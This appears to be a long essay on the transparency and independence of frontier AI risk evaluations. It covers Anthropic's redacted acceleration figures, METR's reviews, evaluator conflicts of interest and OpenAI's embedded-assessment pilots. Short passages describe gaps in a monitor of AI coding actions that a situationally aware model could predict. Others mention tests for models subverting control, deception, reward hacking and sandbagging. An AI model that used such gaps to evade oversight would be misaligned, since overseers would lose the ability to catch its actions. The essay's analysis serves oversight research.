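Anthropic treats crossing this threshold as a possible early warning of something much more extreme, so crossing it would not mean that a catastrophe was close. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's description of that extreme, in which AI research feeds on itself until one year brings the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in scale. Anthropic plans to have several protections ready by the time its models reach the threshold, including much stronger security and complete logs of all critical AI development. Mowshowitz judged that in August it was not close to finishing them.

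The public report came out on 14 August and covered models up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had access to the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From other figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

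The public sentence was true of the central estimate, since 1.97 is less than two. But readers couldn't tell from it whether the estimate was 1.97 or 1.3, and many would have assumed that Anthropic had ruled the threshold out. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.2, which would be precise for a quantity this hard to measure, the chance that the true figure is above two would be about 44%. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, which lowers that chance, though hardly to a level that a reader could ignore. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

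In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgments are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. METR had also accepted the February report's conclusion, though it found the evidence too weak. The problem in August was that stronger evidence existed but the public version left out what it implied.

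### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

On the same day, METR published a companion study of the acceleration itself, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, forecasts and interviews with staff. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

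METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative for reaching them. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure about it. This uncertainty makes the redactions a bigger problem, because outside scientists might have interpreted the evidence differently.

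The main public evidence is a composite benchmark score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. Brinsa reports that METR found this score had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The interval around that estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, allows only for errors in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Nobody could tell from the public scores alone whether the true factor was above two.

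The estimate also depends on which models a reader can see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks someone looking only at released models could have argued that the pace changed just once, with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview. Scores for recent internal models make that much harder to believe. A developer that reported only on released models would omit its most important results, even if it published every score for those models.

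The redactions make the threshold's other condition, that AI is causing the acceleration, the hardest to check. METR estimated AI's share of the increase in October at roughly 80% and called the estimate subjective. Cotra notes that the reasons for believing AI was mostly responsible are redacted. Readers can use the benchmark scores to argue about how fast Anthropic is moving, but they mostly have to trust METR about why it is moving faster.

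Outsiders can still attempt indirect arguments. Cotra notes that progress comes from growth in computing power as well as better research. If overall progress becomes twice as fast while computing power grows at the same rate, research advances must be arriving two to three times as fast. Those advances depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra guesses that labour has to increase about ten times. In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times. The match is interesting but proves little, because the staff voted with emoji reactions and small changes to Cotra's assumptions would change the estimate a lot.

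Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version, concluded from the public text that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That same week, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Both statements are about the autumn, whereas METR assessed the July models, so Cotra could be right even if the public wording in August was also right.

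The news coverage dropped some of the remaining detail. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described development as happening "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", leaving out the finding's wide range and its restriction to well-specified tasks.

Anthropic does disclose some facts that embarrass it. In the August report it disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on its human-feedback platforms for eleven months, during which contractors generated about 133 million exchanges. It also raised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low" because it had overlooked those platforms. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports, but came to value them because Anthropic revealed alarming things that it didn't have to.

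Anthropic removed one incident from the report completely. Before publication, it gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and asked whether the draft omitted or over-redacted anything. The Next Web reports that Claude's review, which Anthropic published, ranked this incident among the most informative about how well the company's models are aligned. The review also argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract version of the incident. A developer's own model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, and this one spent only 24 minutes on the task. Still, the review let readers know that something important was missing, and Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

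### Reasons to withhold evidence

Developers have three main reasons to withhold evidence. The first is that some details are hazardous. A transcript of a model breaking into a widely used program gives attackers instructions until someone fixes the flaw, and a working laboratory protocol may stay dangerous indefinitely. This is the strongest reason, but it justifies withholding only the steps themselves and not the success rate, which doesn't help anyone make a weapon.

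Redactions that protect trade secrets are harder to judge. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic said it redacted material because of misuse risk or commercial sensitivity, the latter only where the public benefit would not justify disclosure. It described its redactions to METR's November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, admitted that these redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster.

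The argument for redaction is partly about safety. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly should not want Anthropic to publish instructions for speeding it up. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves. The conflict is especially sharp in this field because the same information may be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a chart of how much each new training method improved a model would help readers judge the acceleration, but it would also help competitors copy it.

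Developers also need to protect their tests. Published questions end up in training data, and a later model could learn to avoid a monitoring system from a detailed description of it. Anthropic took some of this risk in August when it disclosed, for example, that one monitor checks a 25% sample of potentially impactful actions in common coding tools, and that some other traffic gets far less coverage. It acknowledged that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps. Mowshowitz used those details to criticise the design, notably the decision not to monitor steps in which a model uses no tools. A vaguer description would have given later models less to learn from, but nobody outside Anthropic could have found this weakness.

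None of these reasons justifies the public wording on acceleration. "Close to two, and possibly above it" would tell a competitor almost nothing useful beyond "not yet two". Anthropic could have told readers how near it was to its threshold while keeping every training metric secret.

### What developers can publish instead

Withholding one detail rarely requires withholding everything around it.

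| Reason for withholding | What to keep back | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous detail | The working exploit or protocol | The type of task, the success rate, the number of attempts, the budget and the threshold |
| Trade secrets | Training methods and internal metrics | The estimate with its range, and how far the conclusion depends on the hidden evidence |
| Protection of tests | Questions, answers and scoring code | The number of questions, the grading rules, the human baseline and some retired examples |

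Knowing how much a conclusion depends on missing information is particularly useful. METR had the right to disclose this in November, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This method has limits, because METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

A developer can also let someone else read the text it withholds. Anthropic showed METR five passages it had removed from its public report on Claude Opus 4.6's sabotage risk, according to METR (2026). For the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic went further and asked METR and an internal review team whether the redactions were appropriate. This is a better check because a reader who is only shown the hidden text may have no mandate to object to its removal.

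Readers also need to know how much control the developer had over what was published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They disclosed that Anthropic could have redacted any of their review or stopped its publication, and said that Anthropic had removed nothing and that none of their conclusions had changed. Without such a statement, if a review reports nothing serious, readers can't tell whether the evaluators found nothing serious or the developer cut what they found. Evaluators have reasons to accept such terms, chiefly that they might otherwise get no access.

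*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the fullest argument for publishing the evidence itself. Cotra thinks it is too early for outside evaluators to verify developers' safety claims about the risk of losing control of AI, because the claims are too vague and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Much of the debate about outside evaluators assumes that they will do this. Cotra argues that the field first needs more evidence, and that other scientists must be able to examine it. These scientists may have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they shouldn't also have to trust its judgment on difficult scientific questions.

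Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn from one another's safety work, which is hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid progress than the companies' employees do, could help set standards. People could also judge the evaluators, so it would be harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra accepts some redactions to protect intellectual property. For example, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

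The first benefit seems to conflict with trade secrecy, since Cotra wants competitors to learn from the details that companies prefer to keep secret. The conflict is manageable for most safety work, because a company can explain how it monitors its agents without explaining how it makes them more capable. Safety information is harder to separate from trade secrets when the question is how fast the company's research is going, and the November assessment falls well short of Cotra's standard. METR conceded that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Readers who already distrust METR can do little to test its explanation of the acceleration using the public version.

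Unredacted evidence can be shared beyond a single evaluator without being published. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the assessment at all, and he wants Congress to see the complete version, by subpoena if necessary. Legislators could then read the evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors. They would need technical staff to interpret it, and those staff would face the same ambiguous data that left METR and Anthropic unsure.

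## Commercial pressure and the independence of evaluators

Ambiguous data leave room for judgment, and the people judging often stand to gain from a particular answer. A developer's staff want to release their model on time, and outside evaluators want the developer to invite them back. These interests can change a test result without anyone lying.

Suppose a model clearly solves 12 of 40 hacking challenges and clearly fails 20. On the other 8, it retrieved the hidden string by a route that a grader could defensibly credit or reject. A grader who credits half of those 8 reports 16, the cybersecurity apprentices' average. A grader whose colleagues hope to release the model that week might credit only 2 and report 14, which is below that average.

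People also tend to check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. Suppose a test misses a dangerous model 30% of the time. The team accepts a reassuring result at once, but repeats the test after an alarming one and believes the second result. If the two results are independent, the chance that the team ends up reassured is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51

The repeat looks like extra care, but it has raised the chance of missing the danger from 30% to 51%.

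### Deadlines, access and jobs

The most common pressure inside a company is the release date. Elicitation and transcript review are easy to cut short to meet it. Outsiders who test a model just before its release face the same deadline. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* describes METR's complaint that it had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than the earlier o1. METR wrote that it expected more elicitation effort to produce higher scores. OpenAI denied that it was compromising safety.

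METR has since tried separating its assessments from model releases. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published that May, assesses whole companies instead of single models, and METR plans to repeat the assessment periodically. This removes the release deadline, but a model may already be in wide use by the time the evaluators finish.

Outside evaluators depend on developers in other ways. Only the developer can give them an unreleased model or the records of its training. The developer may also supply computing power that a small non-profit would struggle to afford. Its staff can quickly explain confusing data, but they might stop helping after a bitter dispute, even if the contract stays in force. Developers are also likely future employers, because they need people with the same skills.

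A developer's choice of evaluators can introduce bias even if every evaluator reports its findings honestly. Suppose five honest groups use different methods, and they miss a dangerous model 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the time. On average they miss it 30% of the time. If the developer keeps working only with the three groups that raise the fewest alarms, the average rises to 40%. The developer may sincerely think it dropped the two groups that were hardest to work with.

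### Conflicts of interest are not proof of bias

An evaluator has a conflict of interest when they have an interest that could influence a judgment they are responsible for. Bias is a systematic error in the judgment itself. An evaluator can have a conflict and still report accurately, or be badly biased without having one. A critic who has shown a conflict would therefore need further evidence to prove bias, such as a finding that evaluators with conflicts reach different conclusions from others who see the same data.

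METR's conflict-of-interest policy has staff write down the details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) applies this test to the whole field. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the head of Guidelight, a group that works on AI standards, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ran the AI programme of a philanthropic fund. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies, and a charity funded by their investors, had the same ties to the groups that evaluated the companies.

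Most people would probably trust those groups less, so this is a strong argument about public confidence, but it doesn't show that any particular finding is wrong. Bak-Coleman says the point is the structure, not anyone's intentions.

Medicine offers evidence that commercial sponsorship can affect a study's conclusions. In a Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. But manufacturers may choose to sponsor studies of products they already expect to do well, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sponsorship.

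### The Gujarat trial

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that isolated the effect of auditors' incentives. Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported illegal pollution therefore risked losing a customer.

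The trial lasted two years and covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the state regulator made several changes together:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't pick a lenient one.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
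- In the second year, they also tied part of the auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%, so nearly nine in ten violating plants had passed. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit.

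Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the incentives caused much of the dishonesty, and that replacing bad auditors with good ones would not have been enough. Plants under the new system cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. For example, central payment might have done little without the back-checks.

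### How far the result applies to AI

The Gujarat result applies most directly to evaluators that a developer both chooses and pays. That arrangement may become common. *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. If a law requires an audit but lets each company hire its own auditor, it recreates the system that failed in Gujarat.

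The comparison with Gujarat is less exact for the many current evaluators who take no money from the developers they assess. These evaluators still need access that only the developer can grant, such as access to OpenAI's training records. Paying evaluators from a central fund would not provide that access, so it would remove less of their dependence than it did in Gujarat.

Assigning auditors at random would remove more of the commercial pressure, because a harsh report would no longer affect who got the next assessment. But auditors would have to be interchangeable, and a group that studies biological weapons can't replace one that studies the internal workings of models. Only a few groups have the skills for either. Developers would also have to give access to whichever group was chosen.

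Back-checks are also harder for AI evaluations. In Gujarat, an engineer could measure the pollution from the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. Two AI evaluators who see the same evidence can disagree in good faith about how dangerous a model is, so disagreement alone wouldn't show that either is biased. Back-checks could still work for narrower tasks. For instance, a second team could regrade a random sample of transcripts or rerun a test with a larger token budget.

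AI evaluators also have more to lose from a bad report than the Gujarat auditors did, because they publish under their own names and other researchers can find their mistakes if the evidence is available. There is no evidence that AI evaluators falsify results at anything like the Gujarat rate, and the trial gives no reason to assume they do. But the same auditors behaved differently when their incentives changed, which suggests that an evaluator's good character is not a sufficient safeguard.

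### METR's account of its own incentives

METR has described this kind of pressure in its own work. For the May 2026 report, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which private information it could disclose, it wrote the public report. METR acknowledged that its relations with the companies had shaped this process and led it to leave out some unflattering claims.

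METR's candour is a reason to trust its staff more. But the omissions all favour the companies, and although METR listed the redactions in its November assessment, it has not listed these omissions, so readers can't tell how much they matter. A claim that a company was slow to answer questions might have no bearing on the risk from its models, while a claim that its monitoring staff seemed overworked might matter a great deal. METR is in the best position to know whether the missing claims would have changed its conclusions, but its relationships with the companies could influence that judgment too. Someone without those relationships could check it by reading both the private and public versions.

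### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve evaluation groups, published AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. AEF-1 requires that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator disclose relevant conflicts of interest. It includes a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish, which METR used for its May report.

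In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum went further with *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about embedded assessment, where outside evaluators work inside a developer's premises and systems. Its signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. They asked developers to accept several evaluators with different views, give them the same access as highly privileged employees, and let them publish their methods, findings and terms. They also asked developers not to own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings. They wanted evaluators protected against retaliation, including through funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

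People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first essay by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) then argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has serious gaps. The most convincing objection is that the checklist's question about employment covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

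Bak-Coleman found two cases in which people working on METR's evaluations had ties to a company being evaluated. A contributor to METR's May report, which covered OpenAI, had recently worked there, and the report's checklist didn't mention it. An evaluator in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.

AEF-1's broader requirement to disclose potential conflicts partly addresses this problem. In the Anthropic case, Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks, so readers could learn about the talks despite the narrow question. But the case of the former OpenAI employee shows that evaluators can't rely on the broad requirement to catch everything. The Forum could close this gap easily by asking about the past four years and about any current job talks.

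Even when an evaluator discloses that they were discussing a job, readers can't tell whether the discussions affected the assessment. Removing the evaluator from the relevant decisions would be a stronger safeguard.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars an evaluator from being controlled by the developer it assesses, but not by that developer's competitors. An evaluator controlled by Anthropic could assess OpenAI, although it would have to disclose any stake that Anthropic held. The nearest real example is Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

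The September letter partly addresses this objection, because its condition against ownership or governance covers all frontier AI companies, not only the one under assessment. The condition would probably still allow a minority investment.

Neither document solves the problem that evaluators depend on developers for future access. Bak-Coleman illustrates it with an invented evaluator who gives a favourable report partly from fear of not being invited back. No checklist could reliably catch this, because the evaluator would have to admit to a worry that nobody else can see. Guaranteed funding would protect the evaluator's salary after a harsh report, but it wouldn't oblige the developer to work with that evaluator again. A long-term agreement signed in advance or a legal duty to give access would help.

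### OpenAI's promise and its pilots

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI said these fulfilled commitments under a White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, accepts that this may be true and welcomes the choice of evaluators, but concludes that the pilots fall short of Altman's promise.

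Transluce's six-week pilot covers OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares the pilot's terms with the Forum's letter.

| Term | Forum's letter | Transluce's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None that depends on the findings | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
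| Staff | No condition on who approves them | OpenAI reviews and approves them |
| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged employees | A handful of models and selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Redaction | Only for critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
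| Unreleased models | No exclusion | Access to at least one internal-only model, but no published results about it |
| Escalation | Prompt and unfiltered contact with the board | First OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and a board committee; direct contact with the committee if that fails |

The redaction terms are less alike than they look, because "other non-public information" could cover almost anything an embedded evaluator learns. The rule on internal-only models may matter even more, because Transluce can't tell the public what it finds in a developer's newest models, which are usually its most capable.

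Other terms limit the damage. Transluce keeps editorial control and can say publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions. It will also report which requests for access OpenAI declined. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, so at least one group outside OpenAI's management will see what the public doesn't. But the committee belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI, so it doesn't replace outside scrutiny.

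OpenAI has good reason to vet people who will see its unreleased models, and Transluce says the screening can cover security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI could also use the screening to reject a critic, citing one of those grounds. If evaluators published the number of people OpenAI rejected and the general reason for each, readers could judge whether this was happening.

Transluce also has future access at stake, because it and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its report on the pilot while it negotiates for the larger project. Bak-Coleman warns about this situation, though it isn't evidence that Transluce will soften the report. Transluce chairs the group that published the September letter, and its chief executive signed the letter in a personal capacity. Transluce still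 accepted much weaker terms two months later, which suggests that even a leading evaluator has little bargaining power.

The other pilots differ in scope. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse models' internal processing, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had earlier invested in Goodfire. Goodfire's dealings with the two companies might bias its judgments in opposite directions, but nobody can assume that the biases cancel out.

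Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them aligned or under control. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind its conclusions, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

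Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also lets OpenAI influence whether Apollo can publish some of the most useful evidence.

The rules on conversations may deter people from sharing that evidence. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if employees who are not on an approved list contact Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee hoping to report a problem quietly would know that the company would hear about it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and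 that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find what they have missed.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. One of its staff said the company was already sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models. These points are reasonable. Slack contains customers' information, trade secrets and private conversations, and a pilot is a sensible way to find out what access evaluators need. OpenAI's other argument, that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, is weaker. The Forum had published its letter two months earlier, although no developer has to follow it, and Altman promised employee-like access without waiting for a standard.

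### The dispute with Apollo

Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public less than three weeks after the announcement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI intended to give. Chen also said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while talks continued.

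Both accounts could be partly right, because OpenAI had planned Apollo's work in two stages and more access might follow. But the narrow scope would not support the conclusions that OpenAI asked Apollo to assess. There were four:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

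Records from one part of one model's training could provide evidence on the first claim, but only for that model. They would provide almost no evidence on the third, which concerns what models did when OpenAI's staff used them. In a memo that Faisal quotes, Nightingale likewise judged the access insufficient for the claims in Apollo's assignment.

Apollo risked its relationship with OpenAI by complaining about its access, which is some evidence against the idea that embedded evaluators will quietly accept whatever they get. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the original terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. In Chen's response, OpenAI treated a public statement about access as an attempt at pressure, and a smaller or less well-known group might have kept quiet to avoid that reaction.

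OpenAI also has a political interest in the outcome. Faisal writes that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models and that companies can host outside evaluators instead. This gives OpenAI a reason to make the pilots look credible, and perhaps to ensure that they actually are.

### Pressure towards false alarms

Commercial pressure mostly pushes evaluators towards reassuring findings, but they also have reasons to exaggerate danger. Many groups in the Forum grew with money from donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Some of the movement's largest donors want to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe. A group that kept finding little danger might struggle to justify its next grant. Its staff may also have joined because they already thought AI was dangerous,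 which would make them more likely to accept an alarming explanation for an odd transcript.

Publicity also gives evaluators a reason to report alarming results, which make better headlines than reassuring ones. Some evaluators have products to promote as well. Apollo, for example, offers a monitoring tool called Watcher, and findings that models need monitoring could increase interest in it. Even a developer can benefit from an alarming result, because customers may want a model with extraordinary hacking skills for their own security work.

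Uneven checking does as much harm here as it does under a release deadline. Suppose a test wrongly flags a safe model 10% of the time. A team that accepts every alarm, but repeats any reassuring test and believes the second result, will raise a false alarm in

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

or 19% of cases. A team could avoid both errors by deciding before it sees any results when it will repeat a test and how it will combine the scores.

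These evaluators sometimes publish reassuring results. METR has twice agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its models was low or very low. The laboratory trial with novices found a smaller benefit from AI than experts had predicted. Apollo reported that GPT-5.5 did not underperform when it had a reason to. These results don't rule out a milder bias, such as studying only the behaviours that seem most frightening.

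The same donors can create opposite pressures on evaluators. Bak-Coleman argues that some of the billionaires who fund safety charities also invest in AI companies, and that AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes. A donor who fears a catastrophe may prefer an alarming report, even though that report could lower the value of the donor's investments. Disclosing these interests would help readers see where to look for bias, but usually not whether it makes a report more or less alarming.

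Critics of the field deserve the same scrutiny. Bak-Coleman calls claims that AI is about to destroy humanity "crank" claims, and someone with that view could underestimate how plausible alarming findings are. This possible bias doesn't weaken the objections to AEF-1, because anyone can check them against its text. But it suggests that replacing every evaluator who worries about catastrophe with a sceptic would only change the direction of the bias.

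It would also be hard to find enough qualified people with no ties, since most of the relevant experience comes from working at AI companies or at groups funded to study their risks. Bak-Coleman approvingly cites a compromise that American heart specialists use when writing treatment guidelines. A panel member with a relevant financial tie may join the discussion but may not vote on recommendations the tie affects. An evaluation team could apply the same rule to a former OpenAI employee and to someone whose salary depends on a donor with strong views about AI risk. In a team of six, that might leave only one or two people to make the final judgment, so evaluators would probably need to bring in outsiders to vote.

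## Protocols for a trustworthy dangerous-capability finding

Rules about independence determine who makes the final judgment. Evaluators can also limit how much they have left to judge once they know the score by committing to a set of procedures, called a protocol, before testing. For example, a developer might want to know whether a new model would give a technically trained novice the hacking skill of a cybersecurity apprentice.

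### Decisions before the test

The team first writes down the claim it will test: "A novice with the best public tools and $100 per target cannot use this model to match an apprentice at breaking into unfamiliar software." The claim specifies the attacker, tools, budget, task and comparison, so managers can't later take a narrow result to mean the model is safe. The team also lists what the claim doesn't cover, such as tricking an engineer into handing over a password.

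To set the threshold, the team next gives each of 40 apprentices a working day, their usual tools and 40 of the test's challenges. The apprentices solve 40% on average. The team sets the threshold five points lower, at 35%, to allow for error in that average and for six months of improvement in hacking tools.

The team will report "below threshold" only if the top of the 95% interval around the model's score is under 35%, and "cannot rule out" otherwise. Before testing, it can calculate how often this rule would mislead. With 160 unrelated challenges, the model must solve 44 or fewer to be reported as below threshold. That would happen less than once in a thousand tests for a model with a true success rate of 40%, and about four times in five for one with a true rate of 25%. With only 40 challenges, the limit would be 8 and the 25% model would be reported as below threshold only about 30%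 of the time, so the larger test mainly protects the developer from needless caution.

The team also needs separate challenges for tuning its prompts and harness. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With 40 challenges, this split would leave only 8 to 12 for the final score, far too few to rule anything out. The network also notes that the number of items in each set usually matters more than the percentages. The team in the example writes 200 challenges and uses 40 for tuning.

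For elicitation, the team plans ten runs per challenge at about $10 each, which matches the novice's $100 budget. It counts a challenge as solved if any run succeeds. The reassuring verdict also requires that the last five runs raise the score by no more than two percentage points. If the score is still climbing, the same novice could soon pass the threshold as prices fall and $100 buys more runs.

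Some challenges will end without a clear result because the model refused, the software crashed or the graders disagreed. The team decides in advance to count these as solved when it checks whether the model scores below the threshold. This stops anyone from settling doubtful cases in the developer's favour after seeing the total.

Finally, the team lodges the plan with someone outside the developer. The International Network's glossary calls this preregistration and describes it as best practice. Evaluators document, review and approve the experiments, and even draft the report, before they start work on the model. Drafting the report with blanks for the numbers is useful because evaluators must choose their wording for each outcome before they know which one will occur. Publishing the whole plan could leak the test, so the team can instead publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code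 that would no longer match if anyone altered the plan.

Evaluators can still depart from the plan if they say so. Angulo and colleagues registered three predictions before auditing published evaluations. Only one held, and their main comparison came out in the opposite direction from what they had predicted. Because they had registered that comparison, they could not quietly replace it with one that gave the result they expected.

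### Checks during and after the test

To limit contamination, the team invents a new flaw for each challenge, removes leftover solution files, and monitors network traffic from outside the test environment. It also runs altered versions of some challenges to see whether the model relies on a familiar format.

A program confirms that the model retrieved the right string, and a model grader reads the transcript to judge whether the model used the intended flaw. Two specialists then grade random samples of the grader's passes and failures, without seeing the grader's verdicts, each other's grades or the name of the model. A specialist who sees the verdict first may go along with it, and one who knows that a release depends on the result may grade more leniently or more strictly. The samples have to include transcripts from the model under test, because a grader's error rates can differ between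 models. If the specialists overturn more than 5% of the verdicts in either sample, people regrade every run.

Reviewers check transcripts for refusals, broken tasks, shortcuts and signs that the model recognised the test. They apply the same rules to successes and failures. OpenAI recommends reviewing samples in every assessment and reporting how confirmed cases changed the score. The International Network's safeguard against choosing a favourable run is to label every log as debugging, tuning or final.

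The report then gives the score with its interval, and the score under any other defensible way of handling the doubtful cases. The full record includes the plan, every departure from it, the model version, the settings the team tried and discarded, and all the transcripts. Some of this is too hazardous to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and printing that party's statement in the public report.

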